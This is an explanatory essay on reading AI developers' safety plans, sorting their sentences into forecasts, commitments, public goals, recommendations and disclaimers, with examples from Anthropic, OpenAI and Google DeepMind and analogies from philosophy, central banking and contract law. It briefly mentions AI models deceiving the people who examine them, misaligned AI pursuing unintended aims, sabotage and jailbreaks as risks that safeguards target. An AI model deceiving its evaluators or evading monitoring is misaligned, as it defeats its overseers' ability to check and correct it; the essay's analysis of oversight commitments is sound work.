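# Forecasts and commitments in AI developers' safety plans

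## Two kinds of statement about the future

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies publish plans for dealing with the severe risks that their models may pose, such as help with making biological weapons, or sabotage by the models themselves. Because the plans concern models that do not exist yet, many of their important statements are about the future. Some are forecasts, which can turn out false, and others are commitments, which the developer can break. The two are often worded the same way, and a reader who confuses them may blame a company for a forecast that turned out wrong, or excuse it for breaking a commitment.

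### The plan documents

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the plan calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to lower the risk from a model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic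 potential. Anthropic commits to maintaining protections for models at that level, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the defences, and security against theft of the model. When it introduced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that the original policy was based on if-then commitments. These are pledges that if a model has a given capability, the developer will have given safeguards in place or will delay development or deployment.

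Developers also publish more specific papers alongside the framework. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its test results and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer assesses the combined risk from its models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model, and explains in it whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A roadmap lists safety work still to do, usually with dates.

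### Two sentences from an invented developer

Suppose that a developer, invented for the purpose, puts these two sentences in its plan:

> A reliable deception test will exist before our models can do a month of research alone.

> We will publish a risk report before every release.

A deception test here means a method for telling whether a model is misleading the people who examine it. The sentence about the test is a forecast, a statement that something will happen, which is false if it does not. It predicts that the test will exist before models can do a month of research, and the developer fully controls neither event. The company might hire good people and fund them well, but find the problem harder than anyone in the field had thought. Or the work might stay on schedule while models improve faster than expected. In either case the forecast would be false, though possibly nobody did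 anything wrong. The company may have estimated carelessly or never believed its own forecast, but a reader would need separate evidence to establish that. The forecast could also come true without any help from the company, if a university group built the test.

The sentence about risk reports is a commitment, a statement that binds the speaker to act and that the speaker breaks by not acting. Suppose the developer releases a model on a Tuesday and publishes the report that Friday. The developer has broken its commitment even if the model is harmless and the report is thorough and finds little to worry about. Anyone who meant to read the report before using the model could not do so. If the report comes out on time and the model then causes serious damage, the developer has kept this commitment, and any complaint against it must rest on other grounds.

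Forecasts and commitments are hard to tell apart by grammar, since both can use "will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force, meaning what the speaker is doing by uttering it. "We will publish a risk report before every release" could have the same content but the force of a forecast if a junior employee said it to a friend as a guess about how her employer will behave.

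### The shopper and the detective

The standard picture of this difference comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If all goes well, the two lists are identical when the men leave the shop.

The two kinds of statement differ in how a mistake is corrected. In the philosopher John Searle's version of the example, from his 1975 paper *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a shopper's list reads beans, butter, bacon and bread, and a detective follows him to record what he buys. If both lists say "bacon" but the shopper comes home with pork chops instead, the detective can correct his list by changing "bacon" to "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because the list was meant to govern what he bought, and the error is in what he put in the basket.

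Searle named this difference the direction of fit. The detective's list has a word-to-world direction of fit, because its words are supposed to match the facts, while the shopper's list has a world-to-word direction, because he is supposed to make the facts match the words. Searle used the idea to help classify the things people do by speaking. Assertives (he called them "representatives" in this paper) include predictions. They commit the speaker to the truth of what he says, express a belief, and have a word-to-world direction of fit. Commissives commit the speaker, "in varying degrees", to some future course of action. They express an intention and have a world-to-word direction of fit.

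Searle adds that the content of a commissive is always that the speaker will do something, so a first check on a safety plan is whether a statement describes something the developer will do. Publishing a report is an act by the developer, while the existence of a reliable deception test is a state of the world to which the developer may contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related rule that people can promise only what is in the future and under their control. By that rule, a company could not properly promise a reliable deception test, even if it used the word "guarantee".

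Anscombe offers another check. On her account, expressions of intention differ from estimates of the future in the kind of justification the speaker gives for them. If we ask the invented developer why there will be a deception test in time, a proper answer gives evidence, such as recent results or the number of groups working on the problem. If we ask why there will be a report before every release, a proper answer gives a reason for publishing one, such as customers' need to know what they are buying. If the company replied instead that it had always managed to publish one in the past, it would be forecasting its own behaviour, and a reader should be wary of treating its statement about reports as a promise.

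The shop example is misleading in one respect, because the detective writes after the fact and a forecaster writes beforehand. A forecaster who erases a miss after the event is cheating, but before the event, forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. A commitment is different because, according to the encyclopedia entry, I can withdraw a claim on my own but can take back a promise only if the person I made it to lets me. A developer that publishes a commitment makes it to the general public, and it is not obvious who could release the developer from it.

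### The oracle and the mast

Central banks have had this problem for longer than AI developers, and economists have studied it with data. In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, said that it expected to keep its main rate exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to read such a statement. The committee might have been forecasting that the economy would stay sluggish and inflation low, in which case it would keep rates low anyway. Or it might have been promising to hold rates near zero for longer than conditions would by then require, so that people would expect a boom and spend more in the meantime.

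The economists called the forecasting kind of guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and the binding kind Odyssean, after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. One of the four regularly attended the committee's meetings, but they used only public information to answer their question, which is also all that readers of a company's safety plan have.

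The two readings have nearly opposite implications. If the statement is Delphic, a listener learns that the economy is in worse shape than she thought, whereas if it is Odyssean, she learns that credit will stay cheap even after the recovery. Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters responded to the committee's statements between 1994 and 2007. When a statement led markets to expect higher interest rates, forecasters lowered their estimates of unemployment and raised their estimates of inflation. Standard theory predicts the reverse for a simple tightening of policy. The forecasters had apparently concluded that the committee knew something encouraging about the economy, so they were treating much of the guidance as Delphic. In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (2017), Campbell, Fisher and colleagues attributed the puzzling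 responses entirely to Delphic guidance, but left open whether the committee had also succeeded in communicating Odyssean guidance. These researchers had decades of official statements and could use market prices to measure each one, while readers of AI safety plans have only a few years of documents and no such prices.

Odyssean guidance has a weakness that AI developers' safety pledges share. By the time a central bank has to keep its promise, the promise has already had its benefit, and the bank would rather respond to current conditions. Unlike Odysseus, who was tied to the mast, the bank is bound only by its reputation for keeping its word. An AI developer that pledges to hold back a dangerous model is in much the same position. The pledge reassures people when it is published but costs the company money only when the model is ready to sell.

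Delphic guidance can also concern the speaker's own future actions. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. By that point, it writes, "we expect to have accomplished most of the goals" on its list. This is a forecast, even though the goals are Anthropic's own work. As in the invented example about deception tests, the forecast is that safety work will be finished before a certain capability arrives.

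### Belief and reliance

A forecast invites people to believe the speaker's judgement, whereas a commitment invites them to rely on the speaker's conduct. Suppose a legislator reads both of the invented sentences. She can compare the forecast with what other experts expect, discount it because the company has an interest in sounding hopeful, and make her own estimate. After reading the pledge to publish risk reports, she may decide that her bill does not need a clause requiring them. She would learn something about the company's judgement if the forecast failed, but if the company broke its pledge, she would have neither the reports nor a legal requirement to publish them.

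Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier commitment had always had an escape clause, a stated condition under which the developer may stop following a commitment, but that it was in a footnote and many readers had taken the commitment as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. People would not describe a changed forecast as a broken promise.

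### The public goal

Some sentences in safety plans state public goals, which are neither forecasts nor full commitments. A public goal is a published target that the developer says it will pursue and report on, without binding itself to reach it. Anthropic calls the entries in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals, and states in the RSP that they "are not hard commitments". One goal on the list of 19 October 2026 is to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attacks with minimal or no human involvement.

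If there is no such system on 2 January, Anthropic will have missed a goal without breaking a commitment. It would break one if it did not report the miss, because in the RSP it commits to saying whether it achieves its goals and to addressing any failures in its Risk Reports. One entry includes both a goal and a commitment: Anthropic has set itself a target date of 15 January 2027 for policy proposals on the pace of AI development, and says it will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

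A goal is like the shopper's list, since the developer is supposed to change the world to match it. However, the developer is not obliged to reach the target. Searle's definition of commissives allows for this because they can bind the speaker more or less strongly, and a public goal would bind the developer only weakly.

Whether public goals are a good idea is debatable. In their favour, a company that publishes only what it is sure to achieve will publish very little, and Anthropic says it wants ambitious targets that force its departments to work together. Williams and Freund accept the trade-off on balance, because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But they object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A small case from May 2026 shows why the difference between a goal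 and a commitment matters. Ten days before the 15 May deadline for the first phase of some security research, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it had put the resources into other security work. Because the date was a public goal, this was a change of plan that Anthropic reported, and readers can still dispute whether its reason was good. If the date had been a commitment, the company would have looked like it was excusing itself from a promise.

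### Questions to put to a plan

A reader of a safety plan has to answer several questions in order, because the early answers determine which later questions apply.

1. Is this sentence a forecast, a commitment or a public goal?
2. What would make it false, or count as breaking it, and by when? If it ties a safeguard to a capability, which of them has to come first?
3. Could anyone outside the company find out, and who is the resolver, the person or body that decides whether the forecast came true or the developer kept the commitment?
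4. If it is a forecast, how confident did the developer say it was, and how does that compare with what happened?
5. If it is a commitment, did the developer keep it, break it, or rewrite it before it fell due?
6. Does any law attach consequences to the failure?
7. If a forecast failed and the developer broke no commitment, what does it still owe the people who believed it?

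## Sorting the sentences of a safety plan

Besides stating forecasts, commitments and public goals, developers use safety plans to describe their current models, advise governments and competitors, and say what they can't guarantee. A reader who wants to know what a company has committed to has to separate the commitments from everything else, often within a single sentence, because developers tend to join a commitment to a caveat with "although" or "but".

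### Four questions

It helps to cut a long sentence into its clauses and put four questions to each one.

1. Who acts? If the clause is about what "a frontier developer" or a government should do, it is a recommendation to others. If nobody acts because the clause describes how things stand today, it is a claim about the present.
2. Does the result lie in the developer's power? A company can publish a report whenever it chooses, but it can't decide how skilful next year's attackers will be.
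3. What would show the clause to be wrong? It might be a missing document, a successful attack, or evidence of careless work. If nothing would, the clause is probably a disclaimer, which limits what the developer answers for.
4. Does the developer say that it is bound? The answer may be in a heading, a footnote or an introduction some pages away.

These questions sort the clauses of a plan into seven kinds.

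| Kind | What the developer is doing | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Saying what will happen | It does not happen |
| Effort commitment | Binding itself to do certain work | The developer skips the work or does it carelessly |
| Outcome commitment | Binding itself to a result | The result fails, however hard the developer tried |
| Public goal | Publishing a target to pursue and report on | The developer misses the target |
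| Recommendation to others | Saying what developers or governments should do | Arguments that the advice is bad |
| Claim about the present | Describing its models, safeguards or risks as they are | Evidence that things were otherwise on that date |
| Disclaimer | Limiting what it answers for | Usually nothing |

Readers most often skip the fourth question. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced its descriptions of planned safeguards as "non-binding". The descriptions use "will" throughout (the defence "will employ" four layers, the classifiers "will be" regularly updated), but because of that label, none of them was a commitment.

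The wording of a sentence sometimes conflicts with the status its developer gives it. One entry in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, due on 15 December 2026, concerns independent evaluators who work inside AI companies and includes the words "We will develop and publish a policy proposal". Anthropic can write and publish a proposal, so the wording suggests a commitment. But the company has said that its Roadmap goals are not hard commitments, and only the company can bind itself, so the entry is a public goal. Even so, missing it would be harder to excuse than failing at a research project.

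### A row of Anthropic's threshold table

Version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a table that lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plan for each, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The plan for the threshold covering help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons contains several kinds of statement.

Anthropic begins with a commitment to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it already uses for such models. Most of this commitment concerns effort, such as continuing to pay people who find weaknesses. One part concerns a result, since the classifiers must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first version of its screening programs. This part is fairly safe to promise because Anthropic could test both versions against the same attacks and bring back the old one if the new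 one did worse.

Anthropic then adds a disclaimer, "Specifics may change", and commits to keeping "equally or more robust measures" and to publishing updates in Risk Reports. It could therefore drop a particular tool without breaking the commitment if the replacement were at least as strong and it reported the change.

The sentence "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" is a forecast, as the verb "expect" shows. Under those criteria, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing its model will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic is therefore predicting that it will always be able to make such an argument. Because of the word "continuously", a single period in which it could not would make the forecast false, even if no one had yet been hurt.

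The sentence ends with a disclaimer that Anthropic cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The sentence still contains a forecast, because people can expect things they don't guarantee, but the disclaimer rules out reading that forecast as an outcome commitment.

Suppose someone invents a new way around the classifiers, and Anthropic has no good defense against it for a month. The forecast has failed, but the commitment may be intact if the classifiers are still as strong as the original ones and the other protections are in place. Now suppose Anthropic quietly stops looking for weaknesses and no attacker notices. It has probably broken its commitment, although its forecast may still appear correct to outsiders.

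### Obligations of means and of result

Civil-law systems such as France's distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result, a contrast the French jurist René Demogue set out in the 1920s. A doctor ordinarily has an obligation of means, which is to treat the patient carefully but not to guarantee a cure. A carrier who accepts a parcel for Lyon has an obligation of result, because the parcel must arrive there.

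The distinction between effort and outcome commitments matters most when something goes wrong, because it affects who has to prove what. A patient who does not recover must show that the doctor was careless. A customer whose parcel is lost only has to show that it did not arrive, and the carrier must then prove that an outside event it could not have foreseen or prevented caused the loss. An effort commitment in a safety plan resembles the doctor's obligation, and an outcome commitment resembles the carrier's. Safety plans are not usually contracts, so the comparison does not make them enforceable, but a critic can use it to decide what evidence to look for.

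The UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international commercial contracts, draw a similar distinction between promising a result and promising effort. The factors they use to decide which one a party has promised include the wording of the obligation and the risk normally involved in achieving the result. Reliable defence against attackers who have not yet appeared is a risky result to promise, so unless the wording very clearly promises that result, a reader should assume that the developer has promised effort.

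In the Roadmap, Anthropic explicitly separates effort from outcome. It commits to the effort, saying that it "can and will maintain the rigor of our protections", but says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The baseline is "today", since the protections are to be at least that rigorous, and the heading above the passage is dated 22 February 2026. Anthropic also says in the passage that it hopes and expects its measures to remain sufficient, which is a forecast.

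The two documents do not match perfectly, because the RSP refers to robustness, which is a property of the defences, and the Roadmap refers to rigour, which is how carefully someone builds and runs them. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to assume that Anthropic is promising in the RSP that the defences will not get weaker by the old standard, and declining in the Roadmap to promise that the old standard will be enough. But a critic could fairly ask Anthropic to use the same word in both documents.

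Effort commitments are harder to judge in AI safety than in medicine. A court can ask what a competent doctor would have done, but AI safety has much less settled practice to appeal to, so a promise of "rigour" alone is easy to make and hard to dispute. Effort commitments are more useful when they name the work. In the RSP, for instance, Anthropic commits to sharing final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It says that this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a good result would be evidence that Anthropic did the promised work but little evidence that the work made anyone safer.

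A developer can also promise an outcome that it isn't sure of reaching, if it is willing to wait. An appendix to the RSP covers the case in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model past the policy's threshold for automating research can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic says, it will match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it can. Anthropic may not know how to match them, but it can keep this outcome commitment by refraining from training and releasing models.

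In the same appendix, Anthropic makes a weaker promise for cases where it discovers that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It promises only "a significant effort" to catch up and says that it will not necessarily delay anything, so it would keep this promise even if it tried and failed.

The conditions on these commitments matter as much as the verbs. A third commitment in the appendix applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead and lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies. To show a breach, someone would first have to establish what Anthropic knew or believed about its rivals.

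### The company's plan and its advice to the industry

The right-hand column of the threshold table contains most of the table's demanding standards, and each entry begins with some version of "A frontier developer should make a strong argument". These entries are recommendations for frontier developers, including Anthropic, rather than promises by Anthropic. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but that it will use them to guide its own planning and public policy work.

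It justifies the split with an argument about collective action. The danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy applied the standard to Anthropic itself. Version 2.2 described a commitment to measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which is an outcome commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In their GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate countermeasures.

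The heading of the middle column, which Anthropic calls its plan as a company, also doesn't show whether a particular line is a forecast or a commitment. In the introduction, Anthropic describes such plans as things it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, which sounds like a forecast, but in a footnote it calls the column a summary of commitments.

The four rows also differ in what Anthropic says about its chances of meeting its own recommendations.

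| Threshold | Main elements of Anthropic's plan | What Anthropic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | To meet the recommended standard continuously, without guarantees |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on the threats | Nothing stated |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | To be able to meet the standard continually, without guarantees |
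| Automated research and development | Security research, internal monitoring, alignment assessments, attack testing, externally reviewed Risk Reports | Broadly to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, without unilateral guarantees |

Misaligned AI means AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In the row on novel weapons, the recommended standard would probably require security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to resist even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own plan for that row promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but doesn't say there that the company expects to meet the higher standard. The omission may be an oversight, but a reader shouldn't infer a promise from it. In the row on automated research, the forecast is about how Anthropic ranks among its competitors, so it could be true even if the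 company's safeguards were poor, provided everyone else's were worse.

The same confusion can arise with other documents. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that proposes principles for legislation in one section and lists Anthropic's voluntary actions in another. Amodei (2026) described these actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as first steps towards following the proposed framework. One proposal is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and said it might increase the number over time. A reader who mistook the recommendation for the company's plan would think Anthropic had agreed to wait at least four times as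 long as it had.

### "Will" and "aim to"

Readers also misclassify sentences by relying too much on the verb. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of former Roadmap entries, includes a sentence that begins "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The method had to match or exceed the combined ability of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic went on to say that it had "moderate confidence" of success and that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict", so the sentence looks like an outcome commitment only when read on its own.

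The sentence set a public goal and came with a forecast about reaching it. Nobody can properly promise to solve an open research problem by a date, and Anthropic's stated confidence shows that it wasn't trying to. Anthropic later reported that it had completed the goal, but failing to do so would not have broken a promise. In the same entry, Anthropic also said that it would judge its success in a report comparing its own findings with those of the bounty hunters. That was a commitment, because Anthropic could write the report whatever the research found.

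The RSP contains a version of this trap. In its table's row on automated research, Anthropic says that it will "achieve" an "eyes on everything" state, meaning intensive monitoring of its own AI development. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says only that the same project aims to establish comprehensive, centralised records and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. A footnote to the table resolves the conflict by explaining that the column summarises material from elsewhere in the policy and related documents and should not be read as adding separate plans. The project is therefore best read as the Roadmap presents it, as a public goal.

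The words "aim to" still carry some commitment. The monitoring goal has a target date of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic has committed to reporting whether it reaches its goals. It also says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't carry it out. Readers can therefore look in January 2027 for the result or an explanation. A security goal due on 1 July 2027 is looser, because Anthropic "will aim to achieve a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and a reader can't tell whether that means 60 or 90 per cent.

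"Aim" means much less when the developer attaches neither a date nor a report to it. In the RSP, Anthropic says that it will disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report and "aim to give a brief justification". This firmly commits Anthropic to the disclosure but only to an effort at justification, and it warns that many of its explanations will be very general. Its statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing development in cases the policy does not cover is weaker still, because only someone who knew about the company's internal discussions could tell whether, and how strongly, it had considered a pause.

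### Claims about the present

Some of the most important sentences in these documents don't contain the word "will". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its case on numbered claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". This claim is about the models that the report covers, so evidence about later models can't disprove it. Other claims in the list are partly forecasts, even though they are in the present tense. For example, the claim that a certain catastrophic harm "is likely to be mitigated" is an estimate of what would happen if the danger arose.

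A description of current safeguards can also create a commitment. In the RSP, Anthropic says that when a Risk Report describes safeguards, the company will keep its future practices in line with the description or else track and report noteworthy deviations. If a Risk Report describes a monitoring system, for example, Anthropic can change the system without breaking that commitment, but it must include any noteworthy change in its later reports.

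The hardest cases are announcements that a model or a company has reached a threshold. The RSP's threshold for automated research can be met if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had already made the determination, but had based it on a forecast. If progress over the next few model generations proved ordinary, the forecast would be wrong, though Anthropic might still have been right to make it on the evidence it had.

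This also explains an apparent contradiction between the filing and a system card Anthropic issued the day before. The system card said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both documents could be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned where the company expected its research to go. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evidence about the July models would bear on METR's view, but it could not show whether Anthropic's forecast was right.

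### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing it at every stage. The statement that Astra met the threshold is a claim about the present, and "believe" makes it less certain without making it a forecast.

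In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model found to be at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also required them during development. These are outcome commitments, because weak safeguards would not satisfy them however much work OpenAI put in. OpenAI can keep them by holding a model back, as Anthropic can with its promise to match its competitors. How strict the commitments are depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently". An escape clause in the same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI says it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

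Readers should check the date of any wording from this framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. In September 2026, OpenAI published the post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The post concerns what should be required of developers, and a sentence about such a requirement is a recommendation unless OpenAI adds that it will meet the requirement itself.

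Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. When the company announced the third version in September 2025, it said that it conducts safety case reviews before external launches once a model has reached one of these levels. This statement is in the present tense, so it describes a practice. Many readers will take it as a promise to continue the reviews, and the company probably wants them to, but a careful reader would check whether the framework itself requires them.

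In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its security measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind used the same passage for its plans and its recommendations, while Anthropic puts its own in separate columns. Readers would need a further statement from Google DeepMind to know whether it will apply a particular security level even if its competitors do not.

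## Safeguards due before a capability arrives

Many sentences in safety plans say that a safeguard will be ready by the time models have a certain capability. The deadline is then an event that nobody can schedule, instead of a date. In the invented developer's sentence about deception tests, the safeguard is a reliable test, and the capability is doing a month of research alone.

Developers use "X by Y", where X is a safeguard and Y is a capability, for both forecasts and commitments. As a forecast, it means that X will arrive no later than Y, and it is false if Y comes first. As an if-then commitment, it specifies what the developer will do if Y comes first, which is usually to hold the model back until X is ready. A developer can keep the commitment even if its forecast is badly wrong. If it publishes only the forecast, readers don't know what it will do if Y comes first, which is the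 case that worries them most.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave a detailed account of how these pledges are supposed to work. He had helped METR develop the idea the year before, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. (He uses the letters the other way round, with X for the capability and Y for the safeguard.)

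Karnofsky's main example starts from a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the commitment. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. He has in mind someone with a college education and perhaps six months and $50,000, but no deep expertise, and he suggests that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 per cent. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing development when warning signs appear.

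People who disagree about forecasts can still agree to such a pledge. Someone who expects the capability next year will think the pledge is about to require expensive safeguards, while someone who expects it in 2060 will think it requires little more than some testing for now.

The developer still needs forecasts to keep the pledge without a long delay. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects the tripwire capability in N years and so hires enough people to have its safeguards ready by then. If the capability arrives sooner, the company will have to either hold back a finished model or break its pledge.

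A commitment to have safeguards in place before a capability arrives also requires some forecasting to tell when the capability is close. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could produce a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Developers mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and if a model does badly on those, they infer that it would fail at the harder task. A good score doesn't prove that the model would succeed at the harder task, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer, which makes the safeguards due when tests indicate that the capability is near and requires someone to estimate how near it is.

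The early policies varied in how firmly they tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Karnofsky notes that Google DeepMind had not yet decided which mitigations went with which capability level. The company said that if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. It could therefore comply with this wording without pausing, as long as it thought better tests would stop a model from reaching a capability level before the safeguards were ready.

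Karnofsky does not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulation will be necessary in the long run. He also doubts that anyone will ever be able to completely rule out a tripwire capability in a model.

### Escape clauses

An if-then commitment could force a careful developer to pause while a careless one continues. For early voluntary pledges, Karnofsky proposes an escape clause under which the developer may stop adhering if someone who is not adhering is close to building more capable models. He refers readers to METR for fuller wording.

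The model clause in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is much stricter. The developer must believe that other companies' continued scaling (making their models more capable) poses unacceptably high risks. It must also have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It may then continue scaling in some scenarios, while working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. It must tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

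This duty to speak up lets people check whether a developer has kept its commitment. If the developer passes a threshold without the promised safeguards and tells none of them, it has broken the commitment, whatever its rivals are doing. Under Karnofsky's short version, it could quietly stop adhering. The announcement that METR asks for would also be embarrassing, because the company would have to admit that its systems were part of an immediate catastrophic risk. The embarrassment should discourage frivolous use of the clause, but it also gives the company a reason to look for another way to avoid its commitment, such as deciding that the model has not reached the threshold.

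A more general worry is that if every developer has an escape clause, they may all use it by mistake. Suppose two companies each pledge to wait for a safeguard unless the other goes ahead. Both pledges hold if each company can see that the other is waiting. Otherwise, each may come to believe that its rival is cheating, and both may go ahead in good faith. An escape clause is therefore safer if it is triggered by something a rival has visibly done, such as releasing a model, than if it is triggered by the developer's own belief about a rival's plans.

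### Working out which comes first

An "X by Y" forecast compares two uncertain dates. Suppose a developer gives its deception test a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 30 per cent in 2028 and 20 per cent in 2029. It gives a research capability 20, 50 and 30 per cent for the same years. If the dates are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change our estimate of the other, we can multiply the chances to get the probability of each pair of years.

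| | Capability in 2027 | Capability in 2028 | Capability in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in 2027 | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Test in 2028 | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Test in 2029 | 4% | 10% | 6% |

If a tie counts as success, the forecast comes true whenever the test arrives in the same year as the capability or earlier. Those combinations add up to 80 per cent, and the three failures, in the lower left of the table, make up the other 20 per cent.

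Now suppose new results persuade everyone that the capability will come a year sooner, so that its chances are 20 per cent for 2026, 50 per cent for 2027 and 30 per cent for 2028. The test can't be ready for a capability that arrives in 2026. It has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in 2027, and an 80 per cent chance of being ready by the end of 2028. The forecast's chance of coming true is now

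0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49, or 49 per cent.

The forecast has gone from a good bet to slightly worse than a coin toss, although safety work has not slipped by a day.

Ties account for 31 of the 80 percentage points in the original example, so counting them as failures would also have given 49 per cent. Calendar years are too coarse for this kind of forecast, because a test that arrives in November is little help against a capability that arrived in March of the same year.

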